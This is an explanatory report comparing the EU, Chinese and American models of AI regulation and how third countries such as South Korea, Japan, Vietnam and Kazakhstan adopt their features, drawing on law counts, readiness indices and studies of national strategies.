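# Which AI governance models countries adopt: the comparative evidence

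## What it means for a country to adopt a governance model

Scholars often sort the ways governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) into three governance models, which are recognisable sets of AI rules and institutions associated with the European Union (EU), China and the United States. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) summarises the legal scholar Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023) as contrasting a market-driven American approach with a state-centred Chinese one and a rights-based European one. EU governments hope other countries will imitate theirs, and when they adopted the EU's AI law in 2024, they announced that it "can set a global standard". The question is which model, if any, third countries adopt. A third country is one outside the EU, China and the United States whose choice of AI rules is under study.

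Labels such as "follows the EU" are often poor descriptions because they can rest on quite different facts. One country may get the label for a strategy paper that praises the EU's law, another for a statute that copies half its articles, and a third because its exporters obey EU rules in order to sell in Germany, though its government has passed nothing. Vocabulary can also mislead, because "risk-based regulation", meaning stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm, has parallels outside Europe, although many people think of the phrase as European. China's 2023 rules on generative AI call for "graded management by category", and the American state of Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI in 2024. A useful test has to look for features that only one model has, and it has to fix a date, since all three models are changing.

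### The three models in late 2026

The EU AI Act is a single regulation covering the whole economy. *AI Act*, an overview page from the European Commission (the EU's executive), describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next, high-risk, includes software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit. Makers of high-risk systems will have to keep activity logs, meet accuracy and cybersecurity requirements, and complete a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the product meets the legal requirements. They can often do this check themselves. Chatbots are subject to lighter disclosure duties, and spam filters have no duties. Providers of general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build products on, have separate duties. Fines for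 a banned practice can reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, according to the penalty rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% or €15 million, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

Only part of this applies today. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives February 2025 for the first eight bans, August 2025 for the duties on general-purpose models, and 2 August 2026 for the transparency rules and the start of enforcement. The ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The main part not yet in force is the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union,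 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Its preamble gives delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as the reasons. Even for the rules already in force, enforcement can start in practice only once member states have set up those authorities, according to *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), from the legal blog Data Protection Report.

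China has no general AI statute. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November that the government plans to speed up work on a comprehensive one. For now, regulators write separate rules for each technology. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (software that makes or alters images, voices and video), generative AI, labelling, ethics and human-like companions. The rules for generative AI show the model most clearly. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the AGORA archive of AI laws, requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service able to sway public opinion or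 mobilise people. The measures do not cover research or in-house use if the public has no access.

China's filing system requires two filings for a generative product, one with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the central regulator, for its algorithm and one with the provincial office for the service (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). The central regulator counted 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026, 133 of them new in the previous two months (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on a model already filed. The approach is still spreading to new products such as AI companions, which are subject to content requirements and safety assessments (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

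The United States also lacks a general national AI statute and a single AI regulator. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) describes existing bodies applying their ordinary powers to software, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. Several states have written their own AI laws. Colorado's 2024 act resembled the European approach somewhat, placing duties on developers and users of high-risk systems, but the state has since repealed it and passed a narrower law that no longer mentions discrimination. Observers connect the retreat with industry complaints and with a presidential order that threatens to withhold some federal money over "onerous" state AI laws. The White House has also proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws and rely on existing agencies and industry standards. Some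 members of Congress want more, including a requirement that companies be able to shut down dangerous AI tools. The American model is the hardest to define because much of it consists of choosing not to regulate, and not all states agree with that choice. The checklist below uses the national stance, since that is the part a foreign government can copy.

### A feature checklist

The checklist breaks each model into features that a reader can look for in a national law. The right-hand column lists things that resemble a feature but do not count as one.

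| Model | Feature | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A list of banned uses of AI | A general duty to avoid harm |
| EU | Binding duties for a high-risk class | The words "risk-based" in a preamble |
| EU | Conformity assessment | Testing that companies do by choice |
| EU | Fines tied to turnover | Fines of a fixed amount |
| EU | Duties on general-purpose models | Duties only on finished applications |
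| China | Control of what outputs may say, politics included | A ban on one kind of image, such as sexual deepfakes |
| China | Registration or security assessment with the state before public release | An entry in a public database, with no security review |
| US | No general AI statute | A legislature that has not yet considered the subject |
| US | Reliance on existing agencies | A new AI regulator |
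| US | Reliance on voluntary standards | Guidance that explains a binding law |

Some of the near misses involve the jurisdictions that the models are based on. The EU's newest ban concerns what an AI system generates, so a loose test for "control of outputs" would match the EU to the Chinese model. The Chinese rule is much broader, since it extends to political speech and covers every generative service open to the public. The EU also requires some providers to register their systems in a database, but registration is very different from a security assessment by the state.

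The table omits mandatory labelling of AI content because it is weak evidence of which model a country has adopted. Since 1 September 2025, China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), also in AGORA, have required both labels that users can see and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The EU requires machine-readable marks too, and since 2 December 2026 that duty has covered generative systems already on the market before August, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A third country that requires labels could have taken the idea from either, or from its own experience of faked videos. The Chinese measures also make providers submit labelling materials when they file an algorithm, but if another country did the same, the filing requirement would be the main evidence that it had followed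 China, and the label would add little.

Public support for industry doesn't show which model a country has adopted either, because nearly every government wants an AI industry. The same Chinese measures that control content also encourage domestic chips and shared training data, and the European Commission presents the AI Act as part of a package with its AI Factories and its AI Continent Action Plan.

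The American rows need the most care. "No general AI statute" also describes China and any country that has done nothing, so it is weak evidence that a country chose the American model. Better evidence would be a document in which a government considers a general law and decides to rely on its existing agencies or on voluntary standards instead. Even then, the government may have reached that decision without following the United States. Singapore, in Chee's account, relies on voluntary frameworks and sector rules, which are features of the American model, but this doesn't show where Singapore got them.

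Few countries are likely to meet every criterion for one model and none for the others. A hybrid is a national regime that combines distinctive features of more than one model, such as a law that imposes European duties on high-risk hiring software and also requires chatbot companies to pass a state security assessment before launch. Labelling rules and subsidies cannot make a country a hybrid, because they are not distinctive of any model. Reporting which features a law has is more informative than assigning it to a single model.

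### Four levels of adoption

A feature can also appear at different stages of government action, and later stages are stronger evidence that a country has adopted it. The first stage is a national AI strategy, which sets goals for the whole country but usually has no legal force. A bill is a firmer commitment, though parliaments drop or rewrite many bills. The third stage is enacted law, such as South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. Binding rules made by ministries also count as law here, since excluding them would make China seem to have almost no AI law. The last stage is enforcement, which includes regulators in office, investigations, filings and fines.

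Velland, an invented country, publishes a strategy in 2024 that promises "human-centred, risk-based" rules and names the EU AI Act as an inspiration. A 2025 bill would ban social scoring and set strict duties for hiring and credit software, but it lapses after banks and start-ups object. The government then publishes a voluntary code and tells its consumer agency to use its existing powers. In 2026 the agency fines a lender under an old credit law for using software that unfairly rejected applicants. Velland's strategy and draft legislation look European, but its law and enforcement look American. A researcher who codes strategies and one who counts statutes can therefore both be correct in classifying Velland differently.

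The EU also has a gap between enacting rules and applying them. Its high-risk duties became law in 2024 but do not yet bind any company. A non-EU country whose own high-risk duties take effect before December 2027 will be enforcing this part of the European model before the EU does. Any country that copied the 2024 text and timetable has a version that the EU has since changed.

### Resemblance and influence

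When a third country's law matches the European rows of the table, the Brussels Effect, or the spread of EU rules abroad, is a possible explanation but not the only one. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules in other markets, usually because one product for everyone costs less than separate versions, and de jure when other governments pass similar laws. Crum attributes the de facto effect to the size of the EU's consumer market and the de jure effect to the EU's reputation as a regulator. Crum cites the well-known example of the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law, whose standards Apple and Google adopted worldwide and which inspired Brazil's data protection law. Whether the AI Act will have a similar reach is disputed.

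A count of national laws does not show de facto adoption. People in a country without an AI statute may use products built to EU requirements. A country can also have a statute that resembles the EU's while companies sell a less carefully built version of their products there.

Policy convergence describes a pattern in which the policies of different countries grow more alike over time, whatever the cause. Policy diffusion is one possible explanation, in which one government's choice changes the likelihood that another makes the same choice. Convergence can happen without diffusion. For example, two governments may ban sexual deepfakes in the same year because each has had its own scandal. Diffusion can also make a law less like its supposed model. If a government postpones its duties for high-risk AI systems because the EU postponed its own, that government's law will resemble the original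 AI Act less than it did before.

Crum contrasts the Brussels Effect with Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments facing an uncertain problem watch one another's results and copy selectively, with no central rule-setter. On that account, the EU adopts ideas from other governments as well as supplying them, and two similar laws may both derive from a third. To determine which account is right for a given country, researchers need evidence beyond the legal texts about how the law was written, such as who advised the drafters and which foreign laws they had read.

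## What law counts, readiness rankings and national strategies show

Several organisations publish counts of AI laws, rankings of how prepared governments are for AI, and comparisons of national AI strategies, each covering dozens of countries. They did not design these measures to show which governance model a country follows, so anyone using them that way needs to know what each one counts.

### Counts of enacted laws

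The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), contains the best-known count of AI laws. It covers legislation containing the term "artificial intelligence" in 114 countries between 2016 and 2024. The search found 204 laws, but only 39 countries had passed any, so about two-thirds had no AI statute to compare with a governance model. The bar for inclusion was also low. One French law on the list deals with broadcasting and online piracy, and mentions AI as a tool that the media regulator can use to detect copyright infringement. A Belgian decree sets up an advisory committee.

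The next edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), covers only the G20 and uses data from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. According to a footnote, the numbers may differ from the previous year's because the method has changed. The table gives the totals for the nine countries that appear in both editions' charts.

| Country | Laws 2016–24 (2025 edition) | Laws 2016–25 (2026 edition) |
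|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |

Both columns are running totals and the second includes an extra year, so the five figures that fell could have done so only because the counting method changed. A reader who compared the two editions without seeing the footnote might wrongly conclude that Russia had repealed most of its AI law.

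The 2026 chart shows 96 laws in 14 countries. Excluding the United States (25), China (1) and the three EU members (France, Italy and Germany, with 24 between them), 46 laws remain in nine third countries. South Korea has 17 of these and Japan 10, together more than half. The United Kingdom has 6, Russia 5, Brazil 3 and Australia 2, while Argentina, Canada and India have 1 each. The other five G20 countries, including Saudi Arabia, are missing from the chart, apparently because they had none. The chart does not show whether South Korea's and Japan's laws resemble those of other countries.

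China has many rules on AI but only one law in the count. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the figures, the compilers run automated searches of legislative websites for terms such as "machine learning", apply AI-based analysis to the legal texts and check the results by hand. These searches would probably miss China's rules on generative AI and on labelling because they come from regulators.

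The United States leads the chart, although its national policy is to do without a general AI statute. Its 25 laws include the Take It Down Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. The total excludes state laws, and the states passed 150 in 2025 alone. The chart lists only countries, so it omits the EU AI Act.

A count of AI laws depends partly on the form a country's rules take. A government that faithfully copied the EU would pass one large statute and score 1. One that copied China would issue ministerial rules and might score 0, while one that copied the United States could pass a dozen narrow laws and score far higher than either. Stanford HAI similarly warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. South Korea's AI Basic Act adds one to the country's total, as does each of its other sixteen laws, and South Korea would still rank second in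 the chart without it.

Counting only general AI laws would be more informative. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 40 countries and found that 26 had passed or were drafting a comprehensive national AI law. This is weaker evidence of a movement towards the European approach than it may seem, because the 26 include EU members, which the AI Act binds directly, and more than ten countries that were still drafting, such as Turkey, Peru, China and Japan. Outside Europe, South Korea was the only country the paper named as having passed such a law. A general law also need not follow the European approach, and a Chinese one could consist largely of content controls.

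### Readiness rankings

The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which is meant to show how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries on 69 indicators in six groups: policy capacity, governance, infrastructure, use of AI in the public sector, the spread of AI through the economy, and resilience to the problems AI causes.

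The score depends little on whether a country's AI rules are binding or voluntary. Iida and colleagues chose measures meant to allow for both, because some governments will write a legal framework for AI while others will pursue similar goals through soft law, meaning guidance and programmes without legal force. The United States, which has no general AI statute, ranks first with 88.36 points, and France, which is subject to the EU AI Act, ranks second with 80.81. Readers therefore cannot tell from a country's rise in the ranking whether it has imitated the United States, France or neither.

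Changes in rank are also hard to interpret. China rose from 23rd in 2024 to 8th in 2025, but Oxford Insights also changed what the index measures in 2025. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The new edition also covers how governments promote AI in areas such as health and education, and how they limit its harms. China's rise could reflect new policies, the new indicators or better information, and the ranking does not separate these effects. Spain climbed even further in the same edition, from 31st to 13th. Iida and colleagues warn that China is difficult to measure from outside because its government discloses little and its technology companies operate largely apart from Western platforms. They believe China would rank higher still if complete information were available.

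The AGILE Index, mentioned above for its count of general laws, places China first and the United States second, reversing the previous year's order. Its compilers, who work at institutes in Beijing and received Chinese state funding, attribute the American fall mainly to a "more lenient policy trend on AI legislation" and give the repeal of a presidential order on AI safety as an example. A country that followed the American model would therefore tend to lose points on this index, whereas Oxford Insights tries not to penalise that choice. But a low AGILE score is poor evidence that a country has followed the United States, because it can have many other causes. For instance, Zeng and colleagues find that scores generally rise with income per person.

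Despite such differences, measures of this kind mostly rank the same countries as strong. *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them across about 149 countries: the 2023 Oxford Insights index, the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness, a composite of figures from Stanford's survey, a United Nations index of online government services, and broadband subscriptions per 100 people.

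The five measures have a reported Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, a statistic that shows how closely they move together. For five measures on a common scale, alpha equals 5r / (1 + 4r), where r is the average correlation between pairs of measures. An alpha of 0.93 implies an average correlation of about 0.73, so a country that does well on one measure usually does well on the others.

Their other main figure comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the measures that captures the most variation between countries. The best combination captured about 76%. Five unrelated measures would give about 20%, and five measures that all correlated at 0.73 would give 78%, so the two statistics express nearly the same finding.

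Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues conclude that the indices measure a single underlying factor, which they call national AI capacity. They acknowledge that the indices agree partly because the Oxford index shares components with the United Nations one. Broadband and online services also depend on general wealth and administrative competence, so the shared factor may be broader than AI capacity. The result applies to the Oxford index as it was before its 2025 redesign.

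A country's capacity doesn't indicate which governance model it has adopted. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues point out that the United Arab Emirates and Estonia both count as leaders despite very different political systems. Estonia, unlike the Emirates, is also subject to the EU AI Act. Because the readiness indices are highly correlated, citing three of them in support of a claim about a country adds little to citing one. They are more useful as a control for capacity, since two countries with similar capacity may have written similar laws independently.

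### Strategies and governance labels

National AI strategies have the advantage of stating what governments want, at least on paper. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, checked 205 countries, including some outside the United Nations. By the end of 2025 they had found 95 with a published strategy, 30 with one in progress and 5 whose governments had called for one. Even whether a country has a strategy can be uncertain. Faveri and Bhasin list South Africa as having one, while Stanford HAI describes it as still under development.

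Publishing a strategy also seems to change little in the short run. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues compared online government services before and after countries published their first AI strategy, using countries without one as a control group. The effects over the following three years were small and statistically uncertain. The study examined digital administration rather than AI regulation, but it is a reason not to treat a strategy as evidence of what a government later does.

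Many researchers find these documents through OECD.AI, the policy observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Its repository lists more than 1,000 policy initiatives from over 70 jurisdictions. An initiative can be a strategy, a funding programme or a plan for carrying out either, so the number of entries for a country does not measure how much it regulates. The repository is useful because it gathers official documents in one place and classifies them in a standard way. Faveri and Bhasin consulted it but made their own list, because they considered existing collections outdated or disagreed with the collections' definitions of a strategy.

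Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, used the repository as their main source to study how well the parts of each strategy fit together. Two coders identified each strategy's goals, its methods for anticipating the future and its policy tools, then scored each link between them from 0 to 3. A strategy would get a high score for a link if it named ethical AI as a goal and explained which regulation would achieve it, and a low score if it named the goal but never mentioned it again.

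The study also gives each of 20 countries a governance label. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Australia are "market-led", while China, France, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are "state-directed". Six European countries, including Finland and Spain, are "rights-based", and only Germany is "risk-focused". South Korea, Brazil, India and Italy are "hybrid".

Azin and Zandhessami chose their sample using governance categories from earlier research, so that each type would be present. They then found that the strategies' scores formed clusters matching those categories. Rights-based countries, for example, had the most balanced strategies, and market-led ones were strongest on economic goals. This result is somewhat informative, since the scores might not have matched. But it shows at most that countries scholars already considered similar tend to write similar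 strategies, not that, say, Singapore follows the Chinese model. A stricter test would hide the country names from the coders, group the strategies by their scores alone and only then compare the groups with the categories.

The labels are also inconsistent. Germany is risk-focused in the list of countries and rights-based in the later discussion, and Canada changes from market-led to a hybrid with market-led characteristics. France, Germany, Italy and Finland have four different labels in the list, although the EU AI Act now applies to all of them. The listed strategies date from 2017 to 2021, before the EU adopted the Act, which helps explain the differences. South Korea's "hybrid" label refers to a strategy from December 2019, five years before its parliament passed the AI Basic Act, so the label is not evidence that Korean law today is a hybrid in the sense defined earlier.

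### What 74 strategies have in common

Faveri and Bhasin recorded what the strategies contain rather than labelling them. They criticise earlier comparisons, including *Entangled Narratives* (2025) by Singh, Shehu and colleagues, for describing common themes without breaking the strategies down into their parts. They read each strategy for goals, approaches (the means of reaching the goals) and principles, and built a list of codes from what they found. They then reread every strategy and marked each code as present or absent, keeping the passage that justified the decision.

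Of the 74 national strategies in the final set, 71 include support for national AI research and 68 include ethical use of AI. Building capacity is a goal in 61, and becoming an AI leader in 59. Far fewer have human rights (23) or national security (15) as a goal, and fewer than 30 have an approach focused on legislation and regulation. Because the coding scheme also includes human rights as a principle under ethical use, a strategy could promise to respect them and still not be among the 23.

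Faveri and Bhasin conclude that countries are converging on economic goals and ethical language but still differ over rights and public participation. They also say that convergence sped up after 2020, and that the pattern fits a process in which early movers such as Canada, China and Finland set the terms for others. The similarity is clear, but the evidence for a trend is weaker. Their charts show how many strategies contained each code in each year, which depends heavily on how many strategies came out that year. That number ranged from 3 in 2017 to 18 in 2019. They acknowledge the problem, but say percentages would be unreliable with so few documents a year. They also counted updated strategies as separate documents, so a country that revised its strategy counts more than once.

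The similarity among the strategies does not point to any one model either. Almost any government that writes an AI strategy will want to fund research, and ethical use is compatible with all three approaches. Shared ethical language could also have come from an international body. Of the 40 countries in the AGILE Index, all except the United States and Israel had signed a recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, according to Zeng and colleagues. The code for legislative and regulatory efforts is the closest to the feature checklist, but it does not distinguish European duties for high-risk systems from Chinese control of outputs. It does show that most of these strategies did not focus on legislation.

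Faveri and Bhasin left out strategies that were not in English. They put the number at 11, but their appendix lists 20 countries with strategies in other languages. Six of the 20 are Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, including Argentina, Chile and Colombia, so the results provide little evidence about a region where several governments have been drafting AI laws.

### Regional strategies

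Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with three regional ones, from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They found the closest match in Africa, where only two national goals were missing from the regional text. EU members agreed with the European Commission on regulation and economic aims but gave less attention to diversity and inclusion. The Nordic-Baltic strategies shared ethical commitments but agreed little on how to act on them.

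They suggest that the African Union's strategy served as a template for governments with little AI expertise of their own. A regional strategy can only have influenced national strategies written after it. The EU strategy in the comparison dates from 2025, and all but 5 of the 74 national strategies are older. An earlier EU plan from 2018 could have influenced many of them, but testing this would mean comparing each national strategy with the EU text that existed when it was written.

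Faveri and Bhasin give no date for the African Union's regional strategy. Some of the national strategies they cite, such as Nigeria's from 2024 and Kenya's from 2025, could have followed it. Others may have come earlier, in which case the African Union's drafters could have borrowed from them. The comparison also omits six of the 17 African countries that the appendix lists as having a strategy. Côte d'Ivoire's strategy is in French, and Faveri and Bhasin could not obtain those of Algeria, Ghana, Namibia, Senegal and Sierra Leone.

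## What national AI laws contain, with South Korea's as the worked example

Finding out which features a country has made binding requires reading its statutes, because counts of laws and national strategies do not show this. South Korea's AI Basic Act is a good place to start because it is a general law, has been in force since 22 January 2026, and is often compared with the EU AI Act by commentators. It began as 20 bills, which a parliamentary subcommittee merged in November 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*.

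### South Korea against the checklist

| Model | Feature | In the AI Basic Act? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | List of banned uses | No |
| EU | Binding duties for a high-risk class | Yes, for "high-impact" AI |
| EU | Conformity assessment | No |
| EU | Fines tied to turnover | No, a fixed maximum |
| EU | Duties on general-purpose models | Partly, for systems above a computing threshold |
| China | Political control of outputs | No |
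| China | State registration or security assessment before release | No |
| US | No general AI statute | No |
| US | Reliance on existing agencies | Partly, since an existing ministry enforces a new law |
| US | Reliance on voluntary standards | Partly, for certification and impact assessments |

South Korea's "high-impact" class is the closest match with EU law. A system belongs to it if it operates in a listed area and could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists ten areas, including drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices, hiring, lending and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add more by decree. The EU's list names migration and the courts, which South Korea's does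 not, although the Korean entry on government decisions could cover some of the same uses.

Companies that offer high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, a way to explain results, measures to protect users, human oversight and records of their safety work. These duties are binding, so South Korea's law clearly matches this row. Impact assessments are optional, but public bodies give priority to products that have had one.

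Before launch, a company in South Korea must determine whether its AI system is high-impact, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to decide. The ministry has 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, according to Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*. This procedure determines which rules apply to a product, whereas a conformity assessment checks whether the product meets them. South Korea also has no compulsory third-party check, but it differs less from the EU on this point than it may seem, because many European providers will be able to assess their own products.

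The Korean definition of an AI system is also close to the one in the final EU Act. Article 3 of the Act describes a machine-based system, with some autonomy and possibly the ability to adapt, that infers how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations and decisions. In CSET's translation, the Korean definition contains all these elements except the word "machine-based". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* doesn't show this resemblance because it quotes the EU's 2021 draft, which defined AI as software built with techniques listed in an annex, an approach the final Act dropped.

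The Act's transparency rules require companies to tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI, and to label generated content. Realistic fake images, sound and video need a label that users can clearly recognise, with some flexibility for artistic works. As explained earlier, a labelling rule does not show which governance model a country has adopted.

Under South Korea's Act, operators of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation must assess and reduce risks, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the ministry. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, gives the threshold in the draft decree as 10<sup>26</sup> operations per second, but the Act's threshold is for the total number of operations used in training. Ten thousand chips each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about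 116 days. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Korean figure. It also places lighter duties on smaller general-purpose models, which South Korea does not.

Large foreign AI companies without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative. According to the International Trade Administration, a United States government agency, the duty can apply to a company with any one of the following:

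- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over three months

The EU also requires some foreign providers to appoint representatives, but the requirement depends on the kind of AI they supply rather than their size. South Korea's data protection law already had a similar requirement, so the provision in its AI law is weak evidence that it followed a European model.

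The Act bans no uses of AI, while the EU now bans nine. Unlike China's rules, the Act does not regulate the political views a chatbot may express, or require companies to register a service or pass a state security assessment before release. Other South Korean laws do restrict some content. Lee lists a ban on election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes, and a disputed 2025 amendment that penalises people who deliberately spread "false information". The amendment comes closest to state control of political speech, but it applies to what people publish online, whether or not they use AI.

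### Fines and industrial support

The maximum fine in South Korea is 30 million won, or about $20,000, compared with €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover in the EU. At the exchange rates Lee uses, €35 million is about 2,000 times the Korean maximum. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the 7% limit would be €700 million.

These maximums are for different offences, though. The EU's 7% applies to banned practices, and South Korea bans none. A fairer comparison is failure to label AI content, for which the EU maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover. €15 million is still nearly 900 times the Korean maximum. South Korea's fines mainly cover failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative and disobeying a ministry order. A company that neglected its risk management plan would apparently be fined only if it disobeyed such an order.

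Much of the Act concerns industrial support. The Ministry of Science and ICT's official contents list (2026) has 46 articles, including a 17-article chapter on developing AI technology and industry. That chapter covers data centres, training data, start-ups, skilled workers and expansion abroad. Only five of the 46 articles impose firm duties on AI companies. Others set up committees, ethics principles and penalties, so the lawmakers' description of the Act as 80–90% promotion, reported by Lee, seems too high. Industrial support, like labelling, is not specific to any one governance model.

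The Act has one full European feature and part of another. Its American features are weaker still, since they amount to leaving some checks voluntary and giving enforcement to an existing ministry. "A light version of the EU's high-risk rules, combined with an industrial policy" is a more informative description than "hybrid", though "hybrid" would be defensible.

### The decree and the first year

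The Act left many details to an enforcement decree, which the president signed on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*. The government also chose to delay enforcement, so for at least a year the ministry will investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases. Ministry documents described the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

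In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups by the industry group Startup Alliance, 98% did not feel prepared to comply with the new duties. The ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries by late September 2026. Of these, 212 concerned transparency and 117 concerned whether a system was high-impact, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). The ministry's guidelines let companies use invisible labels if they also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Lawyers complain that the Act itself does not explain this choice.

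A more serious uncertainty is who has to comply. The Act applies to businesses that provide AI or products and services that use it. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports a warning from the lawyer Kang Ji-won that a bank that builds its own software to screen loan applicants could argue that it provides loans rather than AI, and that the Act does not cover it. Kang did not endorse this reading and wants the law to rule it out. If the argument succeeded, it would weaken one of the Act's clearest similarities to the EU AI Act, because lending is on both high-risk lists.

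Parliament has already amended the Act several times, mostly to add support:

- An amendment passed in December 2025 provided a legal basis for AI research institutes, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.
- Changes that took effect in July 2026 tell public bodies to consider AI products first and provide help for people who struggle to use AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).
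- An October amendment requires publicly funded projects to share their training data through a national hub, as 이 (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, reports.

Proposals to make the Act stricter are still bills. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security, and another would classify software that assigns work to employees as high-impact. Others would relax the labelling rules, for example by exempting simple photo edits. In *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, 김 (2026) reports that the national AI strategy committee decided in November that ministries should amend the Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, except in defence. Amendments could therefore change the Act's place on the checklist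 without a new statute.

### Four other laws and two bills

| Country | Status | European features | Chinese-style features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | In force since 2025 | None | None |
| Vietnam | In force since 1 March 2026 | High-risk duties, conformity assessment | No clear match |
| Kazakhstan | In force since January 2026 | Banned uses, risk classes | Possibly a ban on unlawful outputs |
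| Peru | Law of 2023, updated in 2025 | High-risk duties | No clear match |
| Brazil | Bill, still a draft in June 2026 | Risk classes, high-risk duties | No clear match |
| Colombia | Bill, before the House in August 2026 | High-risk duties | No clear match |

Japan's AI Promotion Act is a general AI law that does not follow the European model. It has no risk classes, bans or fines, and its only sanction is public criticism of companies that misbehave. The government writes guidelines, and businesses have a general duty to cooperate with its measures. Regulators cannot force companies to hand over data or give access to their systems, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. Japan has a general AI statute, which the American model excludes, but in practice its approach is closer to that model than to the other two.

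Vietnam's law comes much closer to the EU's. It has three levels of risk and requires a conformity assessment before anyone deploys a high-risk system. Providers can assess most of these systems themselves, but a recognised outside body must assess those on a list drawn up by the prime minister. That list did not exist in March 2026. Existing systems in health, education and finance have until September 2027 to comply, and other existing systems have until March 2027. Both dates fall before the EU's high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Unlike the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law also makes the organisation that uses a high-risk system compensate people the system harms, even if the organisation followed the rules.

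Vietnam has a one-party government like China's, but PPC Land's detailed summary of its AI law includes neither a political test for outputs nor a state security assessment for every public service. The law's definition of high risk does mention national interests and national security, which gives officials room to consider political concerns when they classify systems, but it is much less specific than China's rule on "Core Socialist Values". Other Vietnamese laws that control online speech also affect what a chatbot may say.

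Kazakhstan's president signed its Law on Artificial Intelligence in November 2025. The law sorts systems by risk and bans several uses that the EU also restricts, including social scoring and, with exceptions, reading people's emotions without their consent. In this respect it is closer to EU law than South Korea's Act is. The bans also appear to cover systems that produce content forbidden by other Kazakh laws. That would control what AI systems can output, to an extent that depends on those other laws, but it differs from requiring approval before release.

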